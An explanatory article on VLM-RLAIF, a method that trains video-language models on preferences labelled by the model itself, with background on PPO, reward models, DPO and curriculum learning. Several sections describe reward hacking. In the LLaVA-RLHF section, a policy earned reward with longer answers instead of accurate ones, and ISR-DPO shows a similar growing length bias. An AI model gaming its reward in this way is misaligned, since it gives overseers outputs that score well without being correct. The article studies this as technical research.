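# VLM-RLAIF: training video-language models with reinforcement learning from AI feedback

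## Background: why video models give unsupported answers, and how AI feedback is meant to help

VLM-RLAIF is a method for training AI models to answer questions about videos without straying from what the video shows. Ahn, Choi and colleagues introduced it in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, a preprint released in February 2024 and presented that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok. The five researchers worked at Yonsei University, Seoul National University and the University of Minnesota. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person decides which of two answers is better. Most doubts about VLM-RLAIF arise because the model that decides is the same one whose answers need improving.

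### From frames to words

A video large multimodal model (VLMM) is a language model connected to a visual encoder so that it can answer questions about a video in text. The design comes from models for still images. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced one such model, LLaVA, in which an encoder called CLIP turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each summarise one patch. A small trainable layer then projects these vectors into the language model's input space, the format in which it also receives words. The language model can then process the picture like extra words next to the question.

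*Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) adapted this design to video, and Ahn and colleagues follow it closely. They sample 50 evenly spaced frames per video, and CLIP encodes each one separately, as a still image. The model then keeps only two sets of averages. One set has a vector for each frame, averaged over all its patches, and the other has a vector for each patch position, averaged over all the frames. Both sets go through the projection into the language model.

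This treatment poorly represents anything that unfolds over time. Shuffling the frames would not change the averages for the patch positions. The per-frame vectors keep the order, but each one summarizes a whole frame. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that video encoders built on an image encoder have trouble capturing temporal detail.

### Why the answers drift from the video

An answer is grounded when the video supports its statements, and any statement the video does not support is a hallucination. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a video in which someone wraps a chocolate box in banknotes. Asked to describe the event, the model gives one answer that gets this right and another that describes a person, only their hands visible, stacking money. Both answers go on to mention a ribbon and conclude that this is a gift. The second answer includes the money and the ribbon but gets the action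 wrong, and a single frame of hands and banknotes would probably fit either description.

The authors blame errors like this mainly on training data. VLMMs learn to converse through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example questions with reference answers. Text-only examples are abundant. For images they are much scarcer: Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, set LLaVA's 150,000 synthetic dialogues against the more than 100 million examples behind the text-only Flan models. Video is no better off. Maaz and colleagues assembled 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, and they started from an image model because captioned video was in short supply. (They also built the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, a test in which a GPT model scores answers about videos from 0 to 5 on correctness, detail, context, temporal understanding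 and consistency.)

The quality of the training data is also a problem. Human annotators enriched some of the descriptions behind those 100,000 pairs, but for others Maaz and colleagues used image models to caption individual frames, and such captions contain little about the movement between frames. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and Sun and colleagues found that some dialogues did not match them. These flaws matter more if *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, is right that most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour comes from training on this kind of data and not from the architecture.

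Data explains only part of the problem. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, traces many errors about order, duration and repetition to the architecture, since image encoders and averaging steps tend to discard motion. It traces other errors to expectations that a model learned in earlier training and that override what the video shows. One benchmark in the survey uses synthetic videos in which, for example, a bullet hits a watermelon and the watermelon stays whole; a model may still report that it breaks. These problems persist in models newer than those of 2024, and *MultiToP* (2026) describes hallucination as a key obstacle to reliable video understanding, even with frontier models such as Qwen3-VL.

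With better feedback on answers, VLM-RLAIF might well teach a model not to assume that the watermelon broke. It seems less likely to recover information about movement that the averaging removed before the language model received anything.

### Learning from comparisons

Another weakness of SFT would remain even with more data of the same kind. Whoever writes the reference answers does not know which details the model can detect in a given picture. Sun and colleagues argue that when a reference answer mentions a detail the model cannot detect, training on it teaches the model to guess. SFT also gives the model only answers to copy, so it gets no feedback when its own answers are wrong.

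A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question and a label marking the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way to use such labels, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. The researchers hired 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the answering model, called the policy, so that its answers scored higher. The reward model is needed because the policy produces far more new answers during training than people could compare by hand.

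Some evidence from text models suggests that training on preference labels reduces made-up information. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But this version of GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the preference labels and how much from the written examples.

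InstructGPT, and later VLM-RLAIF, used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. If the score is better than expected, PPO makes the choices that led to that answer more likely; if it is worse, less likely. A single batch of answers can change the policy too much, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the incentive to change the probability of any choice by more than a set proportion, for example 20%, before new samples are collected. They tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 without any limit.

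A reward model only approximates the judgement behind its labels, so even in small steps a policy can drift towards answers that score well without being good. This is known as reward hacking. Partly to prevent it, language-model training often adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead avoids the reward model by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO has since become common for video, and the remedies that Huang and colleagues list include four variants of it and one method based on reinforcement learning.

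### Letting a model do the labelling

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, a study from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of them with a language model's choices. To train an assistant to handle harmful requests safely, they wrote roughly ten principles. They then gave a language model a harmful request, two candidate answers and one of the principles, and it picked the answer that fitted the principle better. They used these choices to train a reward model and called the method RL from AI feedback. The labels for helpfulness still came from humans.

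In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared policies trained on AI labels with policies trained on human labels. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the AI-label policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, and the human-label policy to the SFT model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the AI-label and human-label policies was statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

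Two further experiments are closer to VLM-RLAIF because the labeller was no stronger than the model being trained. In the first, the labeller was the same size as the policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained summariser to the SFT model 68% of the time. In the second, on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues had the model they were about to train score the answers directly, without a reward model. The trained model beat the starting model 66% of the time, so in this setting a model could improve using its own feedback. The small labellers' choices depended noticeably on which answer came first, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

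All of this work was on text, which probably matters a good deal. A model comparing two summaries of a post has the whole post in its input, whereas a model comparing two answers about a video has the same averaged frames, described above, that were used to produce the answers. If the encoder lost the wrapping motion when the model wrote about stacking money, the motion will also be missing when the model judges that answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats how well the AI labeller matches human judgement as one of the key questions for any RLAIF system, and notes that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

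### LLaVA-RLHF, the model for the method

VLM-RLAIF's direct forerunner, LLaVA-RLHF, dealt with images and used human labels. Sun and colleagues released it in September 2023 and described it as the first multimodal model of its kind trained with human feedback. They paid $3,000 to collect 10,000 preferences. Crowdworkers compared two answers about an image and were told to pick the one with fewer hallucinations, and to choose by helpfulness only when neither answer contained any.

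In early runs, the reward model was too weak. It was initialized from the SFT model, so it had the same weak alignment between image and text, and it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. As a result, the policy learned to earn reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues addressed this with a method they called factually augmented RLHF, which gives the reward model extra text to check answers against. For many questions, this text was five existing captions of the image. For others, it was the reasoning that annotators had written to accompany the correct answer. The reward model had this text both during training and when scoring answers, which made it easier to catch claims that plainly contradicted the captions.

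Their comparison of the versions uses LLaVA-Bench, which rates general answer quality as a percentage of a text-only GPT-4's level, and MMHal-Bench, which rates answers to 96 questions they designed to provoke hallucinations.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Human feedback, ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Human feedback, factually augmented | 94.1 | 2.1 |

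Ordinary human feedback greatly improved scores on the general benchmark but left the hallucination score unchanged. The augmented version improved the hallucination score, but the gain is modest for a test of 96 questions. The captions may not explain all of it, because the same method also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with a known answer. Sun and colleagues add that short or evasive answers can score well on the hallucination test, MMHal-Bench.

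Ahn and colleagues kept the idea of checking answers against a written description, but they replaced the crowdworkers with a judge model, which is given the description while it chooses between two answers. The judge also writes the description itself. This is risky because the description may repeat the model's mistakes, whereas the captions in LLaVA-RLHF came from outside the model and could contradict it. However, the judge describes the video one short clip at a time, and Ahn and colleagues conjecture that this brings out details that a single pass over the whole video would miss.

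### The pipeline in order

1. **Fine-tune.** The authors start from an image model of the LLaVA type and fine-tune it on questions and answers about videos, easier examples first. The result is VLM-SFT, which supplies every other model in the pipeline.

2. **Generate answer pairs.** VLM-SFT receives a video and a question and writes two different answers.

3. **Judge the pairs with context.** VLM-SFT describes the video clip by clip, and the joined descriptions form the context. Then VLM-SFT takes the role of judge. It receives the video, the question, both answers and the context, and picks the better answer. The authors collected 40,000 preferences in this way, four times as many as Sun and colleagues bought from crowdworkers.

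4. **Train the reward model.** A copy of VLM-SFT, altered so that it puts out a number instead of text, learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. In the authors' illustration, the answer about wrapping a box in money gets 0.8 and the answer about stacking money gets 0.3.

5. **Run PPO.** The policy begins as another copy of VLM-SFT. It answers questions from existing video training data, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO shifts the policy towards higher scores. The policy that comes out at the end is the finished VLM-RLAIF model.

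## Fine-tuning the starting model: the data and the easy-to-hard order

VLM-SFT affects the final result more than a starting model usually does, because it also serves as the judge and as the base of the reward model. To improve it, Ahn and colleagues roughly quadrupled the training data and trained on the examples with short answers before the ones with long answers. Most of the measured gain came with the change of order, but it's doubtful that the difficulty of the examples is the reason.

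### The model and its training settings

VLM-RLAIF starts from a trained LLaVA model, whose language model, Vicuna, could already answer questions about still images. CLIP encodes the 50 frames, and the averaged vectors then pass through a projection with two linear layers and, between them, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Video-ChatGPT used a single linear layer for this projection.

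During fine-tuning, the model receives a video and a question, and training raises the probability of each successive word of the reference answer. Maaz and colleagues adjusted only the projection and left Vicuna as it was. Ahn and colleagues also adjusted the language model, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes an existing weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

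$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, so the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. Ahn and colleagues set both $r$ and the scaling constant $\alpha$ to 32, so the factor $\alpha/r$ equals 1. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Training only $A$ and $B$ therefore takes much less memory than training $W$. It still changes the part of the model that chooses the words, so the model's answers can take on the length and style of the reference answers.

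Each training stage ran for one epoch, or one pass through its examples, on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The model has versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the comparison of data and order uses the smaller one.

### Three sources of data

The training set has about 327,000 examples. About 80,000 are open video instructions from the datasets used to train Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, another early video model. Many of the video descriptions used to build Video-ChatGPT's dataset are long. One annotator expanded a two-sentence caption about grooming a horse into thirteen sentences, covering the woman's jacket, the raised edge of the brush and the direction of the strokes. GPT-3.5 then wrote questions and answers from descriptions like this.

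Another 67,000 examples come from existing human-labeled video question-answering datasets. One of these, NExT-QA, focuses on why people in a video do things and in what order.

The largest share, 180,000 question-and-answer pairs, is new. Ahn and colleagues generated these pairs from Video Localized Narratives, a dataset that describes the appearance and actions of each object in a video separately. They gave ChatGPT all the descriptions for a video and asked for five questions with answers. The questions had to be about appearance, motion, trajectory or reasoning and directly answerable from the descriptions, and the answers had to be in complete sentences.

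The prompt includes a worked example. In its narrative, a baby girl in a grey T-shirt, on the left of the screen, throws an egg at the head of a man in a red T-shirt who is sitting on a brown mat. The egg falls to the ground and breaks. The five questions cover who throws the egg, what part of the man she throws it at, which side of the screen she is on, what the man is wearing and where he is sitting. Each answer is one short sentence.

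One actual output from ChatGPT is about seven parrots: two grey, three yellow, one green and one white. ChatGPT wrote in one answer that the parrots are eating from a bowl, and in another that the white parrot is walking towards a water container. The two answers don't quite agree, since the white parrot is one of the seven.

This is probably better material than captions of single frames, because the narratives follow each object through the video. The model may still learn little about time from it. In the egg example, three of the five questions can be answered from a still picture, and none is about what happened to the egg after the throw. The narrative also includes speaking and crying, which a model without audio cannot detect. If ChatGPT turned such details into questions, the model would have had to guess, which is the problem Sun and colleagues described for reference answers in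 general.

### Short answers first

Curriculum learning means training on easier examples before harder ones. Ahn and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the reference answer and split the data into 214,000 "easy" examples with shorter answers and 113,000 "hard" ones with longer answers. They trained the model on the easy group and then on the hard group.

The paper divides the data by answer length because longer answers often require a deeper understanding of the context and more skill in forming complex sentences, and because length gives a clear rule for the division. It compares the easy-to-hard order to the way people learn, from basic concepts to advanced tasks.

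VLMMs mostly have trouble interpreting video, while the argument about sentences, though reasonable, concerns writing. Vicuna could write long, fluent paragraphs before it had any video training. Answer length probably has some connection with visual difficulty, since a longer answer has more statements to get right, but the connection is loose. Counting seven moving parrots and telling whether the watermelon in the synthetic video broke are both hard for a model that receives averaged frames, yet each takes a one-word answer. A long answer can consist largely of scenery that any single frame shows.

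### What the data and the order each added

Ahn and colleagues compared three versions of the model on the Video-ChatGPT benchmark. The last two columns below give the differences between neighbouring versions.

| Criterion | Open instructions only | All data, no curriculum | All data, short answers first | Change with data | Change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.32 | 2.43 | 2.79 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
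| Detail | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.82 | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Context | 3.03 | 3.09 | 3.37 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
| Temporal understanding | 2.16 | 2.19 | 2.28 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Consistency | 2.23 | 2.19 | 2.49 | −0.04 | +0.30 |
| Mean | 2.45 | 2.49 | 2.75 | +0.04 | +0.26 |

About 87% of the total gain came with the curriculum. Quadrupling the data by itself added almost nothing, and consistency fell slightly. The paper reports one score per version, so changes of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be noise, but a mean gain of 0.26 is less likely to be. Using a bigger model gave a gain of about the same size. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 2.69 without the added data or the curriculum.

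The bigger model improved in different areas, though. Its temporal understanding score was 0.22 higher, whereas the curriculum raised that score by only 0.09, its smallest gain on any score. If the curriculum had helped the model follow events, we would most expect to see the improvement in temporal understanding.

The percentage also doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the order. Ahn and colleagues added the human-labelled questions and the object-centred pairs together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. They also didn't try the curriculum on the open instructions alone. The extra examples may have helped only when they came before the long answers, rather than mixed in with them.

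### Is difficulty the reason?

The curriculum changed more than the order of difficulty. In particular, the model finished its training on long answers. The benchmark's detail score rewards answers that cover all the major points of a video and include specifics, so practising long answers could raise that score without the model perceiving anything new. Correctness rose even more than detail, but this could also be an effect of fuller answers, which have more chances to meet the grader's criteria. The scores therefore can't show whether the model understood the videos better or just gave fuller answers.

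The drop and recovery in consistency would fit this explanation too. This score measures how well the model's answers to similar questions agree. A model that trains on a mixture of single sentences and paragraphs may switch between the two, while one that finishes training on paragraphs probably answers in one style. This is a guess, since Ahn and colleagues don't report how long the models' answers were.

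Sorting by length probably also sorted the data by source. The paper gives no cut-off length or breakdown of the two groups, but the published examples of object-centred answers are short, and the open instructions often require long ones. If nearly all the open instructions were in the final stage, they would make up about 70% of it, compared with a quarter of the whole dataset. Maaz and colleagues took the videos for both their training data and their benchmark from ActivityNet-200, so the model may have finished training on the examples most like the benchmark.

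The added data and the curriculum together also raised average accuracy on three other tests (MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA), from 53.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model without them to 54.6% for the finished VLM-SFT. Long answers bring little advantage on these tests, because a word or two is usually enough to answer correctly. However, the tests may be insensitive to differences between models, since the 13-billion-parameter version averaged only 54.3%.

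### Other experiments with order

Ahn and colleagues don't report a run with the order reversed, or one that splits the data randomly into two stages of the same sizes. Other researchers have made similar comparisons, but not for video or with answer length as the measure.

In the closest case, *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA models for still images on preference pairs, using a variant of DPO. They measured difficulty by combining the model's uncertainty with two comparisons of the images in each pair. After each of three stages, they reset the reference model, the fixed copy that DPO uses to limit how far the policy moves.

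With these resets, sorting the data lowered the share of MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations from 40% to 32% (from 38 to 31 of 96 answers). In a test of 300 image descriptions, the share that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 9% to 7%. Without the resets, sorting lowered the MMHal-Bench share from 42% to 38% but slightly raised the share for descriptions, from 9% to 9.7%.

Reversing the order did more harm. The share of descriptions with invented objects rose from 10% after the hard stage to 11.3% after the medium stage and 12.3% after the easy stage. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn from simple examples before complex ones. The steady rise could be explained equally well by the easy pairs being poor material to finish on. Most of those pairs also came from a single dataset, so the effects of difficulty and source are again hard to separate.

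The effect of training order can also be small. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) reports that an image-reasoning model averaged 50.8% accuracy across eight benchmarks when trained from easy to hard, and 50.0% when trained from hard to easy.

For text-only mathematics, even whether easy-to-hard order beats hard-to-easy varies. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on the same 20,000 problems in shuffled, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order, and no order was best throughout. One of their difficulty measures, the number of reasoning steps, is probably the closest to answer length. With this measure, Llama-8B scored 60.4% on the school-level test GSM8K after easy-to-hard training, 62.5% after shuffled training and 70.9% after hard-to-easy training. On the harder MATH test, it scored 21.9% after easy-to-hard training and 20.3%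 after hard-to-easy training, but with 512 problems per test that gap could be chance.

The curriculum in VLM-SFT may still help, but these doubts make the missing runs worth doing. They are feasible because Ahn and colleagues have released their code and the added training data. Splitting the data randomly into two stages would test whether dividing the training is enough by itself. Reversing the order would test whether the direction matters, but the model would then finish on short answers, so the grader would need to compare answers of similar length. Another run could keep the answer lengths mixed and put the open instructions last, to test whether the gain came from ending on data that resembles the benchmark.

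## Collecting AI preferences, training the reward model and running PPO

After fine-tuning, VLM-SFT generates the feedback used to improve it. In the paper's tests, this stage raised benchmark scores more than twice as much as the added data and the curriculum did. It produced about three fifths of that gain even without the written descriptions, which are the method's main novelty.

### Writing the answers and the context

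Ahn and colleagues took the questions from Video-ChatGPT's dataset. VLM-SFT answered each question twice, with a short prompt asking for helpful, detailed and polite answers. The two answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The paper doesn't report the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words and therefore how much the answers differ.

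VLM-RLAIF produces the context by cutting the video into clips of up to 20 frames, giving VLM-SFT each clip with the instruction "Describe this video in detail", and joining the descriptions into one text. A 50-frame video would make three clips, which is also the number in the best version of VLM-RLAIF.

One plausible reason clips help is that they give the judge a rough order of events, which it might not get from the averages for the patch positions. Those averages lose the order of the frames, whether they cover 50 frames or 20. With three clips, the joined text describes the start, the middle and the end of the video in order.

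### How the judge chooses

The judge is prompted to consider the video and the context together, choose the "most preferred (least wrong)" answer, and give a concise explanation. It must state its choice before the explanation, so the written explanation can't influence the choice. Only the choice becomes part of the preference pair.

In the paper's example, the judge compares two answers to a request for a detailed description of a man lifting weights. In answer A, he lifts 90 kg, struggles with 95 kg, fails at 100 kg and walks away in frustration. In answer B, he looks comfortable lifting 90 kg, 95 kg and finally 101 kg. The context describes a man who works up from 90 kg to 101 kg, lifting the weight over his head each time. The judge picks answer B because the video does not show the man struggling.

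Ahn and colleagues mark answer B as the grounded one, so this label is probably right. But the explanation gives little sign that the judge checked the video. It repeats the context almost word for word, then answer B's remarks about personal fitness goals. If the description had mentioned a failed lift at 100 kg, the judge would probably have picked answer A and explained that choice just as fluently.

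How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes VLM-SFT makes, since it wrote both the description and the two answers. If a mistake is occasional, the description will usually contradict the wrong answer and the label will be correct. But if VLM-SFT misreads some type of movement nearly every time, the description will contain the same error, and the label will favour whichever answer shares it. Preferences collected this way should therefore be better at removing occasional hallucinations than habitual ones.

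Ahn and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with human choices. They also don't mention showing the judge each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did to cancel out the effect of position. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends largely on the quality of what the model generates. Their project page lists the preference data as public, so other researchers could have people check a sample.

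### The reward model

For training the reward model, the paper names a cross-entropy loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other. Sun and colleagues, whom the paper cites for this step, write the loss out. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

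In the chocolate box example, the scores of 0.8 and 0.3 differ by 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and reversing the scores would give 0.97. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The loss gives every label the same weight, even when the judge could hardly decide between the two responses.

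The reward model's prompt lists four criteria for a good answer:

- **Accurate:** it makes no statements that the video does not support.
- **Helpful:** it serves the user's needs while staying grounded in the video.
- **Natural:** the language flows and is not repetitive or awkward.
- **Concise:** it gives the necessary information briefly and clearly.

The judge's prompt doesn't include this list, but the reward model learns what to score highly from the judge's choices. The wording of the reward model's own prompt probably has much less influence. If the judge tends to pick longer answers, the reward model will learn to favour length even with an instruction for brevity in its prompt.

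VLM-RLAIF calls this whole stage "context-aware reward modeling", but the reward model does not receive the context. In the paper's diagram, the context goes only to the judge, and the reward prompt has no place for it. In LLaVA-RLHF, by contrast, the reward model did have captions. The reward model in VLM-RLAIF has to predict, from the video alone, choices that the judge made using a description. This avoids describing every video again during PPO, but when the policy invents something new, the reward model has no text to check it against.

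### Running PPO

PPO uses a value model to predict, from the answer so far, what reward the policy will get. The advantage, $\hat{A}$, is the actual reward minus this prediction. Ahn and colleagues initialize the value model from the reward model, so it starts with some information about which answers score well.

For each word $t$, let $\rho_t$ be the word's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard PPO objective, which training maximizes on average:

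$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose the policy gave "wrapping" a probability of 0.30, the advantage is +1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.36, a ratio of 1.2, increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Now suppose updates driven by other words lower the probability to 0.21, a ratio of 0.7. The clipped term is 0.8, but the objective uses the minimum, 0.7, so raising the probability again would still increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues used the minimum so that changes beyond the limit count only when they make the objective worse.

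The penalty for moving away from the starting model enters through the reward. In the form that Sun and colleagues use, the quantity to maximize is, on average,

$$r(\text{video}, x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{video}, x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid \text{video}, x)}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.3 points. Ahn and colleagues don't write out an objective, but they cite earlier work that used this penalty, so VLM-RLAIF probably has it too.

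VLM-RLAIF runs PPO for one epoch on 100,000 questions, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter reward model. It uses QLoRA (rank 64, $\alpha = 16$), a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in compressed form. The questions come from the Video-ChatGPT dataset, which has only about 100,000, so PPO almost certainly reuses questions whose reference answers the policy had already been trained to reproduce. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, set aside separate LLaVA conversations for preferences and reinforcement learning.

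The paper omits the learning rate, the batch size, the clipping range $\epsilon$ and the penalty weight $\beta$. It also doesn't mention a penalty for long answers, which is probably the most important omission. LLaVA-RLHF deducted 10 points from a detailed description a quarter of the maximum length. Without a similar penalty, any preference for long answers in the labels could carry over to the policy.

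### What each part added

Ahn and colleagues tested the context by changing what the judge received. All scores are from the Video-ChatGPT benchmark.

| Criterion | VLM-SFT | RLAIF, no context | RLAIF, one clip | RLAIF, three clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.79 | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| Detail | 2.82 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| Context | 3.37 | 3.74 | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| Temporal understanding | 2.28 | 2.78 | 2.97 | 3.23 |
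| Consistency | 2.49 | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.32 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.49 |

RLAIF without context accounted for 0.46 of the total gain of 0.74. Describing the video in one pass added 0.17, and splitting it into three clips added another 0.11. The split improved temporal understanding most (+0.26) and slightly lowered consistency, roughly as we'd expect if clips mainly show the judge the order of events.

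The temporal score rose by a total of 0.95, the largest gain in the table, and more than half of that came without any context. This is hard to explain if the averaged frames contain so little about time. PPO may have taught the policy to make better use of the per-frame vectors, which keep the order. Or the grader may give more credit to answers that narrate events in sequence, even if the sequence is wrong. Training with random labels, or always labeling the longer answer as better, would help separate better judgement from a change in style.

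All five scores rose steadily as Ahn and colleagues increased the number of preference pairs from 10,000 to 40,000. They didn't test more than 40,000, so it's unclear where the gains would stop.

The size of the reward model made less difference. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the mean benchmark score was 3.37, compared with 3.49 with the larger one. Average accuracy on the three short-answer tests was 54.6% for VLM-SFT, 64.1% with the smaller reward model and 65.6% with the larger one. Most of the gain over VLM-SFT didn't require a reward model larger than the policy.

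Ahn and colleagues also report that the 7-billion-parameter VLM-RLAIF clearly beats the 13-billion-parameter VLM-SFT. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger model's published mean score of 2.69 comes from a version without the added data and the curriculum, which raised the smaller model's score by 0.30. The same gain would bring the larger model to about 2.99, still well below VLM-RLAIF's 3.49. The claim probably holds, but with a lead of about 0.5 instead of 0.8.

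### An outside judge that reads captions

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) questions whether an SFT model can reliably check answers against a video. Its model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, gets feedback from ChatGPT, which never receives the video. GPT-4V first wrote a detailed caption from ten frames. The SFT model then answered each of 20,000 questions six times, and ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5 after reading the caption and a reference answer. Unlike the judge in VLM-RLAIF, ChatGPT wrote its explanation before the score. The researchers paired an answer that scored at least 3 with one that scored below 3, which left about 17,000 pairs. The scoring cost under $20.

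They trained on these pairs with DPO. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's loss above, but the score of an answer becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{video}, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \text{video}, x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. Training thus raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, with no value model and no new answers along the way. Average accuracy on three short-answer tests rose from 62.7% to 70.8%.

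Zhang and colleagues also compared their judge, ChatGPT with captions, against GPT-4V with video frames. On 490 videos, the two preferred the same answer more than 70% of the time, excluding ties, and their scores had a correlation of 0.47. This agreement is moderate, and because GPT-4V also wrote the captions, both judges could share its mistakes. An outside judge is still less likely to repeat the particular errors of the model being trained, but the method depends on a stronger model and on captions that may omit what the question is about.

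### Repeating the cycle, and the problem of length

The VLM-RLAIF group moved to DPO but kept the self-judging. In *ISR-DPO*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) started from the LLaVA-Hound SFT model, trained it once on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, and then had it generate and judge its own answers in further rounds, up to a ninth version. In each round, the model also revised its previous description of the video, with a warning that the description might contain errors.

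Repeating the process revealed a bias towards longer answers. Without context, the judge's preferred answers grew longer as the rounds went on, and so did the model's benchmark answers. In one example, the model is asked why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick. The first version answers in one sentence. The ninth quotes the on-screen text that gives the actual reason, but then adds advice about lip balm and general remarks about practicality. With context, the preferred answers were shorter.

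The ISR-DPO paper also checks AI preferences against human ones, which the VLM-RLAIF paper does not. For each of 100 questions, 15 annotators compared two answers. The model trained without context matched the human preference 59% of the time, and the model trained with context matched it 75% of the time. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The 16-point gap is probably not chance, but the two judges' training also differed in other ways, so the context may not account for all of it.

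These figures don't transfer directly to VLM-SFT, an older model with a different visual encoder. If its judgements were about as good, roughly 10,000 of the 40,000 labels would contradict human preference even with context. The 59% figure makes the ablation above more puzzling, since a judge only slightly better than guessing would have produced the largest part of the gain. This is possible because a weak signal can add up over 40,000 pairs, but a consistent bias toward length or a certain style would add up too.

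Better agreement with people also improved the final model only slightly. Averaged over seven question-answering tests, accuracy after the last round was 75.6% without context and 77.0% with the rewritten descriptions. Keeping the first round's description throughout, which is closest to what VLM-RLAIF does, gave 76.2%.

### Reward designs from 2026

Later work has tried to get more out of the judgement than one verdict on a whole answer. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains generative reward models, which write out their reasoning and then name the better answer. VLM-RLAIF's judge is a simple model of this kind, but it was not trained to judge. MSRL rewards the model when its verdict matches the preference label. Such labels are scarce for images and video, so the model trains first on 400,000 text-only comparisons, then on comparisons in which captions replace the images and videos,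 and finally on the images and videos themselves. This raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images, from 66.6% to 75.9%.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, list VLM-RLAIF among methods whose feedback is too coarse. In the weightlifting example, the label favours answer B as a whole and doesn't indicate whether answer A went wrong at 95 kg, at 100 kg or in the man's frustration. Their method, CuRe, splits a description into single claims and has a model check each one against the video. A supported claim gets full credit if it matches a claim in a reference description and half credit if it doesn't, and an unsupported claim gets none. A description with six matching claims, two supported claims that don't match and two unsupported claims therefore has a precision score of 0.7. The reward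 also includes a score for covering the reference claims and a penalty for length.

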